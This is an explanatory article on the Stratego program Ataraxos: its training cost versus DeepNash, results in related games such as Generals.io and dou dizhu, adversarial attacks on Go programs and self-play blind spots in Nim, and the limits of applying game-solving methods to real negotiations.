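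Other researchers have worked on faster simulators. *Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for describing board games so that a GPU can run them, which could spare researchers from writing a new simulator for each game.

The reported speed suggests that Ataraxos's simulator was no longer limiting how fast it could train. At an average of 380 moves per game, 163 million games come to about 62 billion moves. At two million moves per second, the simulator could play them all in under nine hours. Even if every game had lasted 2,000 moves, it would have needed only about 45 of the 168 hours in a week. Most of the remaining time must have gone to running and updating the networks.

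### Where the saving came from

At Ataraxos's cost per game, DeepNash's 5.5 billion games would have cost about $270,000. Cheaper games account for the drop from at least $3 million to $270,000, a factor of 11 to 17. Playing fewer games accounts for the rest, from $270,000 to $8,000, a factor of 34.

The Ars Technica report gives the simulator much of the credit for the low cost, but a faster simulator could not have made DeepNash cheap. Only 256 of DeepNash's 1,024 chips played games. The other 768 used the results to update the network. If the games had taken no time at all, DeepNash would still have needed those 768 chips, so its bill would have fallen by only a quarter, to at least $2.25 million. (This assumes that the 768 chips were not often waiting for games to finish. If they were, a faster simulator would have saved more.)

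The rest of the saving per game must come from newer hardware and from differences in the networks and how efficiently they ran. The amount of computing in a chip-day depends on the chip. Google designed its chips specifically for neural networks, while GPUs are more flexible, and both kinds improve with each generation. DeepNash was playing on Gravon by April 2022. Ataraxos played Niemeijer in July 2025, according to Actu Alt Plus, so its GPUs could have been about three years newer than DeepNash's chips.

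In its main training run, Ataraxos played about 1.5 million games per GPU per day, 16 to 24 times as many as DeepNash's 60,000 to 90,000 per chip per day. The news reports don't name the GPU model, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from hardware. The table shows how much would remain unexplained under three assumptions about the hardware.

| If one GPU did the work of | Remaining speedup from the simulator, networks and other programming |
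|---|---|
| 1 DeepNash chip | 16–24 times |
| 3 DeepNash chips | 5–8 times |
| 10 DeepNash chips | about 2 times |

Comparing costs in dollars partly corrects for such differences, because faster chips usually cost more to rent. But the price of a given amount of computing tends to fall over time, so DeepNash's developers could probably have trained it for less in 2025, using the latest chips instead of the ones they had in 2022.

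### Why did Ataraxos need fewer games?

One likely reason is the training method, which makes large changes early and small ones later. In small-game tests by Rudolph and colleagues, similar methods were usually less exploitable than DeepNash's after the same number of steps. Those tests don't show that the advantage would grow to a factor of 34 in Stratego.

Search probably lowered the training cost too. DeepNash had to learn everything it needed during training, but Ataraxos can use search to correct some of its network's mistakes during a game. Its network may therefore not need to be as good, and a slightly weaker network takes fewer games to train.

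The simulator may have contributed indirectly to the low training cost. When a training run takes a week on 16 GPUs, a small team can try several versions of its method and keep the one that learns fastest. A team that needs 1,024 chips for two months per run can try far fewer.

The factor of 34 could also exaggerate how much faster Ataraxos learned, because it compares the total number of games each program played. Programs usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. If DeepNash had been nearly at full strength after 2 billion games, a fairer ratio would be about 12, and the other savings would matter as much as the smaller number of games.

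To separate these causes, researchers could train a program by DeepNash's method with the new simulator, using the same GPUs and network size as Ataraxos. Any remaining difference in the number of games needed would come from the learning method. The news reports don't describe such an experiment.

### Ataraxos against DeepNash

The news reports don't mention any games between Ataraxos and DeepNash either. Zewe writes that Ataraxos performs better than "the next best models", and the Ars Technica report calls it much stronger than DeepNash, but neither gives a head-to-head score.

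Ataraxos is very likely stronger than DeepNash, judging by their results against people. DeepNash ranked third on Gravon, behind two people, while Ataraxos played about 300 Elo points better than the most successful player in the game's history. If DeepNash had been that far ahead of the best humans, it would very likely have ranked first, although a ranking based on 50 games leaves some room for error.

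This comparison can't show how large the gap between Ataraxos and DeepNash is. They played different people, three years apart, and in games with hidden information, the program that does better against humans doesn't always beat the other directly. For instance, DeepNash's bluffs might mislead Ataraxos's belief model, which was trained on a different policy.

A match between Ataraxos and DeepNash would also help explain the low training cost, especially if Ataraxos played half the games without search. If it won those games, its network would have learned more from 163 million games than DeepNash's did from 5.5 billion. If it won only with search, part of the apparent saving in training would come from the extra computing it does before each move.

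## Does the approach work in other games?

The Ataraxos team applied the same design to three other games. According to InternetUA, the resulting programs beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, beat the best existing programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu, and mastered the cooperative card game Hanabi. InternetUA gives no scores, so it is hard to judge how strong the programs were. More detailed evidence comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which another team reached superhuman play with self-play alone.

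A network trained on Stratego boards can't take a hand of cards as input, so the Ataraxos team must have trained new networks for the card games. Zewe writes that the system outperformed top human players in other strategic "games", plural, but InternetUA mentions human opponents for only one of the three, Barrage.

### Barrage Stratego: fewer pieces, more risk

Barrage uses the normal Stratego board, but each player has only eight pieces: a Marshal, a General, a Miner, a Spy, two Scouts, a Bomb and the Flag. They can start on any of the player's 40 home squares. The opponent sees which squares are occupied, so only the pieces' identities are hidden. The pieces can be arranged on those squares in 8! ÷ 2! = 20,160 ways, compared with 1.4 × 10³³ possible arrangements in the full game.

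That is only about 15 times the number of hold'em hands, and a computer can easily list them all. Barrage is therefore a poor test of whether a program can cope with an enormous amount of hidden information, but a better test of how it handles risk. Each piece is an eighth of the army, and a player who loses the Marshal to the Spy has only one strong piece left. The single Bomb can't seal off the Flag, because even a corner square has two neighbouring squares. One wrong guess can decide a game of Barrage, whereas players of full Stratego often have time to recover from an unlucky attack.

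Luck therefore matters more, and it takes more games to show who is better. If no match could be drawn, a program exactly as good as its opponents would win three matches in a row one time in eight. Beating three champions is strong evidence of greater skill only if the matches were long or the scores lopsided. InternetUA also leaves unclear whether the three held their titles in Barrage or in ordinary Stratego.

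### Hanabi: hidden information among partners

In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to lay out each colour in order. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. To give a hint, players point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. The team starts with eight hints and gets one back for each discard. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

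Hints in Hanabi are scarce, so good players infer more from them than their literal content. Suppose the red 1 is on the table and a teammate hints that a player's newest card is red. The teammate would be unlikely to use a hint on a useless card, so it is probably the red 2. A Stratego player reasons the same way about why an unknown piece has advanced, although the opponent wants them to guess wrong.

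A Hanabi team doesn't need to randomise, because some fixed plan for all its players does at least as well on average as any random mixture of plans. But the partners need to follow the same plan. Two programs trained separately might each score almost perfectly with a copy of themselves but badly together, because one uses a hint to mean "play this card" and the other uses the same hint to mean "keep this card". So a program that has mastered Hanabi in self-play may be a poor partner for a person.

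Hanabi is the least surprising of the three successes, because Sokota and colleagues had already come close to perfect scores in 2023 with the kind of search that Ataraxos later used.

### Dou dizhu: two against one

*Dou dizhu* ("fight the landlord") is played by three people with a 54-card deck, which includes two jokers. One player, the landlord, has 20 cards, and the other two, the peasants, have 17 each. On each turn, a player either passes or beats the last card or combination played, such as a pair or a straight. The landlord wins by getting rid of all their cards first. If either peasant finishes first, both peasants win.

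The landlord doesn't know which of about 2.3 billion ways the other 34 cards are divided between the peasants. Fewer of these divisions differ in ways that matter, since suits make no difference. The peasants can't see each other's cards either, and have to cooperate through the cards they play. For example, a peasant whose partner has one card left should usually lead a low single card, even if that breaks up a good combination.

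This makes dou dizhu a different kind of game from Stratego. If the peasants could see each other's hands and make every decision together, they would in effect be one player, and the game would be a two-player zero-sum game. Because they have to act separately, an equilibrium policy no longer has the guarantee that makes it so attractive in Stratego.

A smaller game shows what goes wrong. Two peasants each secretly choose to attack on the left or the right, and the landlord secretly guards one side. The peasants win only if both attack the unguarded side.

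| How the peasants choose | How often they win against the landlord's best reply |
|---|---|
| Both always attack on the left | 0% |
| Each tosses a separate coin | 25% |
| Both follow one coin that the landlord can't see | 50% |

If both peasants always attack on the left and the landlord always guards the left, the peasants never win. This is still a Nash equilibrium, because if one peasant switched to the right, the two would be attacking different sides and still wouldn't win. In another equilibrium, each player picks a side by a separate coin toss, and the peasants win a quarter of the time. Which equilibrium a program finds therefore matters a great deal in this game. It wouldn't matter in a two-player zero-sum game, where all equilibria give the same average result.

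In a two-player zero-sum game, the most one side can guarantee itself is exactly what the other side can hold it to. That also fails here. Without a shared secret coin, the peasants can't guarantee themselves more than a 25% chance of winning. But the landlord can't be sure of holding them below 50%, because two peasants who happened to pick the same side would beat a landlord guarding a random side half the time.

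The theory behind Ataraxos gives little assurance that the approach will work in dou dizhu, which mixes competition and cooperation. The proof that magnetic mirror descent converges applies to two-player zero-sum games, and the result that small search steps don't make play worse applies to fully cooperative games. Still, the wins over other programs show that the approach can work in dou dizhu in practice.

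How much these results show depends on the test. A program that plays both peasants in Dou Dizhu has a partner whose habits it learned in training, which is easier than playing alongside a stranger. The test also has to even out luck in the deal, for instance by having each deal played twice with the sides swapped. InternetUA doesn't describe how the team did this.

### Generals.io: self-play without search

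In Generals.io, each player starts with one square, the general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, and tries to capture the enemy's general. Players see only the squares they own and those next to them. A scoreboard shows how much land and how large an army each side has, but not where. Generals and captured castles produce one unit every two turns. Every 50 turns, each owned square also gains a unit. When armies meet, they cancel one for one. Both players move at the same time, every half second.

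*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned Generals.io in seven days on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-days, compared with 128 for Ataraxos. The researchers entered it in the game's public one-on-one rankings for two months without changing its network. It came first in all ten weekly tables and won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%).

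By 20 September 2026, it had also beaten the two highest-rated humans, 189–67 and 32–18, scores that correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points. The community considers the first of them, who plays as Mithraaaa, the best player of all time. The longer series leaves no real doubt that the program was stronger, but the shorter one is less conclusive because the 95% lower bound for the program's win rate is only 51%.

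Some of this lead may come from speed. The program and its opponents were both limited to one move per half second, but a person playing at that pace will miss things they would see in a slower game. Ataraxos's win over Niemeijer may therefore be better evidence of its strategic skill, even though the match lasted only 20 games.

The program's network, a transformer with about 15 million adjustable numbers, takes in the board and some remembered facts and outputs a probability for each move. The program doesn't look ahead and has no separate belief model. It was trained with PPO, always playing against its current self. The only reward from the game was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the training method added a reward for randomness.

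This is close to how Ataraxos learned. Straka and colleagues identify Ataraxos's training method as magnetic mirror descent, as the lecture notes suggested, and say their own method would become the same if they added a penalty for differing from the previous policy. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a walkthrough of the project, argues that PPO's limit on the size of each update already has the same effect. That is plausible in practice, since the two methods did about equally well in the small games that Rudolph and colleagues tested. But the convergence proof depends on the exact form of the penalty, so it doesn't apply to PPO.

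### From a complicated method to a simple one

The project's earlier program, which began as a master's thesis, needed far more help. It first learned to imitate strong players from 16,320 of their games, then trained against three past versions of itself so that it wouldn't adapt too closely to one opponent. It also received extra rewards for having more land, units and castles than the enemy. Without those rewards, it settled into an extremely aggressive style, which worked against many people but lost to those who defended well.

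The earlier program reached the top 25. The new one doesn't use the human games, the pool or the extra rewards, and it beat the earlier program 22–1. A failed connection caused the one loss.

The new program is probably stronger because it trained much more. The old simulator managed at most 8,800 turns a second on a 64-thread processor, while the new one reaches 42.8 million on a single GPU. According to the walkthrough, the new program trained for 260 billion timesteps. The simulator could run that many in under two hours at top speed, so most of the week must have gone to running and updating the network, as with Ataraxos. But the researchers also switched to a different type of network, so the 22–1 score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra training and how much from a better network.

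The researchers did help the new program in one way, by starting the two generals only 2 to 6 squares apart and increasing the distance in stages. Each stage ended when the network could win 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. Without this help, the network would have had almost no wins to learn from, because a network that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general on a full-sized map.

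### Testing the ingredients one at a time

Straka and colleagues also trained programs with and without particular features. Some of these features came from Ataraxos, so the tests give a rough idea of which ones may have mattered in Stratego too.

| Feature | Effect in Generals.io |
|---|---|
| Playing with a running average of the network | 65 Elo points stronger on average after the early stages, falling to 32 late in training |
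| Learning only from the moves with the most surprising results | 150–250 points stronger after 24 hours |
| Extra rewards for land, army and castles | 150 points stronger after 24 hours, but only 90 after 48 |
| Different ways of shrinking the updates over time | No clear difference among three runs |

The running average, which Ataraxos also used, combines the network's adjustable numbers over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. This is easy, unlike averaging the policies themselves, and it can work when the networks come from nearby points in the same run and are therefore similar. Straka and colleagues suspect that the average smooths out abrupt changes and preserves good replies to opponents the network no longer meets, but they consider the reason for its success an open question.

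The second feature, which they adapted from Ataraxos, saves computing time. After each batch of games, the program compares how well each move turned out with the network's prediction. It then learns only from the moves with the biggest differences in either direction, which made up a quarter of all moves in the final program. Many of the other moves came from positions where one side had already won, so there was little to learn from them. Programs that used this filter learned about as much per game as those that didn't, but each round of training took less computing time, so they completed more rounds in a day. Something similar may help explain why Ataraxos needed so little computing per game, but not why it needed so few games.

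Straka and colleagues report that the Ataraxos team considered the exact way of reducing the step size and the reward for randomness critical. In the test of schedules in Generals.io, reducing them quickly at first or at a steady rate gave similar results. This suggests that the exact curve matters little, though each schedule was run only once. All three runs started with large changes and ended with small ones, so the test doesn't show whether a program could do without the reduction altogether.

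The researchers also found something like a belief model inside the network. A transformer contains many *attention heads*, components that determine which parts of the input to combine. One of the 56 heads tended to focus on where the enemy general was likely to be. After the two sides met but before the general came into view, it focused on the correct 3-by-3 block of squares 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess, and was within one block of the right place 79% of the time.

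The result suggests that a program can learn to estimate hidden information just by learning to win, though Straka and colleagues don't claim that the network relies on this head to choose its moves. Ataraxos needs a separate belief model because its search plays out complete boards.

### Fog of War chess: search without self-play

In *Fog of War chess*, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. They aren't told when they are in check, and they win by capturing the enemy king. Obscuro, a program by Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm, has beaten leading human players at the game, including the top-ranked one. Zhang and Sandholm presented Obscuro at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

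Obscuro takes its estimates of how good a position is from Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, and does the rest by searching during the game. It did not learn by playing against itself. Its search is closer to a poker program's than to Ataraxos's. Before each move, it builds a small game out of positions that could be on the board and looks for an equilibrium in it, planning for both sides. To keep this game small enough to search, it leaves out positions that matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player thinks the other knows.

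Fog of War chess suits this approach better than Stratego does. Both players know the starting position, and uncertainty builds up as unseen pieces move, whereas in Stratego uncertainty is greatest at the start. Ordinary chess programs also provide excellent position estimates for Fog of War chess, and Stratego had no comparable source.

### Which ingredients are needed?

| Program | Game | Learned the game by self-play? | Looks ahead? |
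|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash | Stratego | Yes | No |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | Yes | Yes, adjusting its trained policy once |
| Straka and colleagues' program | Generals.io | Yes | No |
| Obscuro | Fog of War chess | No | Yes, solving a small game |

AI systems have reached superhuman play in Generals.io without search and in Fog of War chess without self-play in the game itself, so games with hidden information don't always require either technique. Ataraxos used both, but Stratego may not require both. DeepNash reached only expert level without search, but its training method was also different, so the lack of search may not be the reason it fell short of superhuman play. Ataraxos's network might have beaten Niemeijer without search.

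A program that doesn't look ahead might not have won by as much at Stratego. Generals.io players have half a second per move, so a network that can choose good moves immediately already has an advantage. Stratego players have more time to think, and without looking ahead, the program would not use that time.

All three superhuman programs avoid simply learning or playing whatever scores best against the opponent's current policy. Ataraxos uses its penalties, the Generals.io program uses a reward for randomness and a limit on each update, and Obscuro looks for an equilibrium. Any of these methods can keep a program from moving too quickly to a best reply that an opponent could then exploit. The Generals.io program did not need more elaborate protections against cycling, such as pools of past opponents, once it could train for long enough.

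All of this evidence comes from two-player games. The Generals.io simulator also supports two-against-two games and free-for-alls, but Straka and colleagues leave learning in those versions for future work. Among the competitive games here, only dou dizhu tests whether a similar approach works when players must cooperate against an opponent.

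## Could an opponent find a way to beat it?

A program can beat the best human players and still lose to an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. This happened in Go, where people then learned to copy the winning strategy. Ataraxos could have a similar weakness, and 20 games against Niemeijer were too few to rule it out.

### Calculating exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues calculate exploitability, the best possible opponent's gain against a fixed policy, as follows:

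expl(π) = [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)] ÷ 2

J is the first player's average score. The program uses policy π₁ when it moves first and π₂ when it moves second, and π₁′ and π₂′ can be any policies an opponent might choose. The first term is the highest average score an opponent could get by moving first. The second is the program's lowest possible average score when it moves first, and subtracting it adds the opponent's gain in those games. Dividing by two gives the opponent's average gain per game.

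Suppose a program plays rock 36% of the time, and paper and scissors 32% each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock 36% of the time and loses to scissors 32% of the time, for an average gain of 0.04. The gain is the same in either role because both players choose at once. The exploitability is therefore [0.04 − (−0.04)] ÷ 2 = 0.04, and the opponent's effective win rate is 52%.

Such a small bias is very hard to notice. After 20 games, the opponent would be 0.8 points ahead on average, but luck would typically shift the result by 3.7 points in either direction. The average lead would reach twice the typical effect of luck only after about 1,700 games.

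To calculate exploitability exactly, a computer has to find the best reply in every situation the opponent could face. When information is hidden, it also needs the probability of each hidden arrangement. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation as barely feasible for fixed-bet hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. Stratego's game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ states. Checking 10¹⁸ states per second, a computer would need about 10⁵¹⁷ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe (about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds).

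### Training an opponent

Researchers can instead train an opponent to beat the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle this because the program's policy is fixed. The opponent's average gain is a lower bound on the program's exploitability, since the best possible opponent would do at least as well. If a trained opponent gains an average of 0.03 points per game against the rock-paper-scissors program, that program's exploitability is at least 0.03.

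Timbers and colleagues checked this approach on Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where they could calculate the exact answer. Their neural networks found 86% to 97% of the possible gain. In chess, they trained opponents against successive versions of their own AlphaZero-style program. They found a way to beat an early version, but not those trained at least twice as long. They suspect that the opponents never won against the later versions and so had no wins to learn from. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a program has no weakness.

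They also point out that exploitability can be a crude measure of skill. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The amount of training an opponent needs to find a winning strategy helps tell them apart.

In poker, which also has hidden information, programs have done well against each other while being far from equilibrium. In 2016, Lisý and Bowling's *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* tested leading programs with a quick search for profitable replies. All of them, including the second- and third-best in that year's computer poker competition, were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand and so loses an average of 0.75 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. The programs that simplified the game by treating similar hands as identical could lose more than 3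 big blinds per hand.

### The blind spot in Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They kept KataGo's network fixed and trained another program to beat it.

The attacker began with a random network and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When looking ahead, it could query KataGo's network to predict the replies, but the researchers didn't let it read the numbers inside. They started it against older, weaker versions of KataGo so that it could win some early games, then moved it to stronger ones.

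The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the corrected version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. It lost most of the games even when it searched far more than it needed to beat any human.

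| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so more search is not a practical defence. Training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat.

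Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the trick against several of the best Go programs.

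### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games, initially 0.08%, started from positions where such a ring was forming. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network KataGo usually uses. They then trained new attackers against each program.

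| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project. All the attacks in the table use some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version, which sometimes gave away two stones for no reason and let the attacker rescue a group that had looked lost. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it worked less well against deeper search.

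The defences worked well against the attacks used in training but didn't stop new ones, though they did make them harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. People could still carry out some attacks by hand. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of games, includes Pelrine's March 2024 win over the December 2023 version of KataGo, though KataGo was playing with almost no search.

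Changing the type of network didn't help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weaknesses come from self-play. A program playing against a copy of itself may never learn to punish a mistake that both copies make. The researchers suggest that DeepNash's training method might find and remove such weaknesses, but they did not test this.

### A simple rule that self-play missed

Nobody knows the best move in most Go positions, so it is hard to measure how often a Go program is wrong. Nim, a children's game, has an exact solution, so *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) used it to test an AlphaZero-style program that learned through self-play. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) announced the study's publication in the journal *Machine Learning* that March.

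In Nim, players take turns choosing a heap and removing one or more counters from it, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find a winning move, a player can write the heap sizes in binary, where the digits stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1, and count the 1s in each column. A player wins by leaving an even number of 1s in every column after each move.

| Heap | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 counter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
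| 3 counters | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 counters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 counters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 counters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In this position, the only winning move is to take 7 counters from the heap of 9. That leaves 2 counters, or 0010 in binary, and changes the column totals to 0, 2, 2 and 4. Zhou and Riis's trained network gave a 97.4% probability to taking 8 counters, a losing move. The program hadn't found the winning move after more than 4 million search simulations.

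The position is only one move away from the starting position, which has heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. From that start, the program correctly takes all 9 counters from the largest heap. Its training probably included few games in which the first player took 2 counters from the heap of 7 instead, because that move is a mistake.

With five heaps, the network eventually learned to tell winning positions from losing ones about 90% of the time. Its accuracy was just over 60% with six heaps and close to 50%, no better than guessing, with seven. Two experiments suggest that the network's main problem was learning the odd-and-even rule. When the researchers replaced the network with a table that stored each position separately, the program chose the right move in five-heap Nim about twice as often. When they gave each player separate heaps, which removes the need for the rule, the network learned the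 best strategy within ten rounds of training.

Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in every legal position. A champion can succeed by steering games towards positions it knows, but a trained attacker learns to steer games away from them. Riis said in the university's announcement that "impressive performance alone is not proof" that a system has learned the underlying principle.

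The study used a small program, and Zhou and Riis don't rule out that an AlphaZero-style program could master Nim. Stratego probably depends less on exact rules of this kind, though it has some. When one piece chases another and both move one square at a time, each move changes the distance between them by one. If that distance is even on the chaser's turn, the chaser can't catch the other piece until one of the players moves a different piece. This should be easier for a network to learn than seven-heap Nim, because it involves only two pieces.

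### Does Ataraxos have such a weakness?

Neither AtaraxosAI's match archive nor the news reports mention a test against an opponent trained to beat Ataraxos. The best available evidence is therefore the series against Niemeijer, who won only one of 20 games even though he knew the program wouldn't adapt.

His result makes an easily found weakness unlikely. If he had found a trick halfway through the match that worked as well as Pelrine's did in Go, he would have won about nine of the last ten games. But he could have missed a small weakness, like the bias in the rock-paper-scissors example, or one that required a style of play no human would normally try.

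The series doesn't set an upper limit on Ataraxos's exploitability, because that limit would have to hold for every possible opponent. It doesn't set a useful lower limit either. Niemeijer averaged −0.7 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, which shows only that exploitability is at least −0.7, and it can never be below zero anyway.

People can also overlook a serious weakness for years. KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it. But when Wang and colleagues published their attacks in 2022, they knew of nobody who had previously exploited those weaknesses.

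Ataraxos may be harder to exploit than KataGo because its training probably used penalties that help keep strategies from cycling, but cycling may not have been KataGo's problem. KataGo's network misjudged positions it had rarely or never seen in training, and Ataraxos's networks could do the same. The convergence proofs for magnetic mirror descent don't rule this out, since they assume exact scores.

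An opponent could also try to mislead the belief model. In the earlier Miner example, Ataraxos put the chance of a Bomb at 60% and the average value of attacking at 0. If the opponent always kept Captains still, the true figures would be 43% and about −0.09. Leaving the Captains idle would weaken the opponent's own play, so it would have to learn when the trick was worthwhile.

Training an attacker might be fairly cheap. The main Go attack used 14% as much computing as its target's training. The same share for Ataraxos would be about 18 GPU-days and cost around $1,100. The cost would rise sharply if Ataraxos searched before every move. At ten seconds per move on one GPU, playing its side of 100,000 games would take about 2,200 GPU-days. Researchers could save money by training the attacker mostly against Ataraxos's network without search, then testing it against the full program.

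Timbers and colleagues' method couldn't be used unchanged against Ataraxos, because it keeps a complete list of the possible hidden arrangements and their probabilities, and Stratego has too many to list. An attacker would have to sample arrangements from its own belief model or play without looking ahead, as DeepNash does.

If the attacker moved first in half the games and averaged a score above 50%, Ataraxos's policy could not be an equilibrium. About 400 games would distinguish a 55% score from an even match. If the attacker never scored above 50%, the result would be harder to interpret, because the attacker might have failed to learn, as may have happened in chess.

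## Could it help with real decisions?

Ataraxos might one day help people make decisions when the other side is hiding something, but all its reported results come from games. Zewe suggests that it could "someday" help with military manoeuvres and that researchers could adapt it for business negotiations or cybersecurity. Gabriele Farina says that in real problems like these, "you often don't have the luxury of enumerating through all the possibilities". In Stratego, Ataraxos sampled from the possibilities instead.

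MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now* quotes Ars Technica reporter Jacek Krywk's objection that board games have fixed rules and clear winners, while negotiations, financial markets and wars usually don't. The Ataraxos team replies that the gap is smaller than it looks, because work on any real problem starts with a simplified model of it.

Ataraxos learned Stratego in a simulator that applied the actual rules, so a move that won in training would also win on the board. In a real problem, the program could choose perfectly within a simplified model and still fail because the model was wrong.

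### What the method takes from a game

Neil Burch, who helped solve a two-player form of hold'em, told Card Player in 2015 that games make great example problems because their rules are well described and scoring makes programs easier to evaluate. Ataraxos relied on both features and three others. Suppose a company wanted its help buying a warehouse.

| What Ataraxos had | In Stratego | In the warehouse sale |
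|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Every legal move is known | Either side can add terms, stall or find another partner |
| A fast, accurate simulator | It applies the real rules | It would have to predict how the owner reacts |
| A clear score | Win, draw or loss | Price, but also timing, risk and future dealings |
| Known players | Two, with opposite aims | The owner's aims are unknown, and lenders or tenants may matter too |
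| Millions of repetitions | 163 million games | One sale |

The first difficulty is that people's aims are unknown. A Stratego player doesn't know where the enemy Marshal is, but does know that there is exactly one. Ataraxos's belief model can misjudge the probabilities, but the game's rules limit what each hidden piece could be. There are no comparable rules limiting what a warehouse owner might want.

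Suppose the warehouse is worth $10 million to the company, which can make one final offer. The company believes the owner's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anywhere from $6 million to $10 million. Its best offer is then $8 million, which the owner would accept half the time, for an average gain of $1 million. But if the true range is $8 million to $12 million, perhaps because the owner has grown attached to the place, that offer will practically never succeed. The best offer would have been $9 million, for an average gain of $250,000. More computing wouldn't correct the mistake, because the company assumed the wrong price range.

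### Why equilibrium is less useful in a negotiation

Now suppose the company learns that the owner would accept $6 million. Any price between $6 million and $10 million leaves both sides better off, so this is not a zero-sum game. Each side privately writes down a limit. The company's is the most it will pay, and the owner's is the least they will take. If the company's limit is at least as high as the owner's, the sale goes ahead at the price halfway between them. The table gives the gains in millions of dollars.

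| | Owner's limit is $7 million | Owner's limit is $9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Company's limit is $7 million | Company 3, owner 1 | No sale |
| Company's limit is $9 million | Company 2, owner 2 | Company 1, owner 3 |

If both write $7 million, neither can gain by changing only their own limit, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both writing $9 million is also an equilibrium. Two copies of a program might settle on $7 million in self-play and make a deal every time. If the program then met an owner who insisted on $9 million, there would be no sale, and the company would miss a gain of $1 million.

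In Stratego, an equilibrium policy guarantees an average score of at least 50% against anyone, however strangely they play. In the warehouse sale, neither limit guarantees the company anything. An owner who refuses a profitable offer out of pride hurts both sides, and the program can't prevent that just by playing its equilibrium strategy. It would need to know something about how this owner bargains.

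It couldn't learn that from practice with real people, because 163 million negotiations at one a day would take about 446,000 years. Language models could stand in for people, and some researchers already use them as experimental subjects. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested four models in repeated games about conflict. All four responded similarly to rule changes, but they differed greatly in how belligerent they were to begin with. A program trained against one of them might therefore be badly prepared for another, let alone a person.

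Some business decisions are much more like games. A sealed-bid auction has written rules, a deadline and a price, although bidders still have to guess what the item is worth to their rivals. Cybersecurity is somewhere in between. A computer can simulate attacks on a network quickly, and the attacker's gain is often the defender's loss. But real attackers may use a flaw the defender doesn't know about, so the simulation would leave it out.

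### What happened after the poker programs and DeepNash

Researchers had similar hopes for earlier programs. In January 2017, Libratus, a poker program by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown, beat four professionals by a total of $1,766,250 in chips. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Frank Pfenning, the head of the computer science department, predicted benefits for business negotiation, military strategy, cybersecurity and medical treatment planning. Nine years later, Zewe suggests the first three as uses for Ataraxos.

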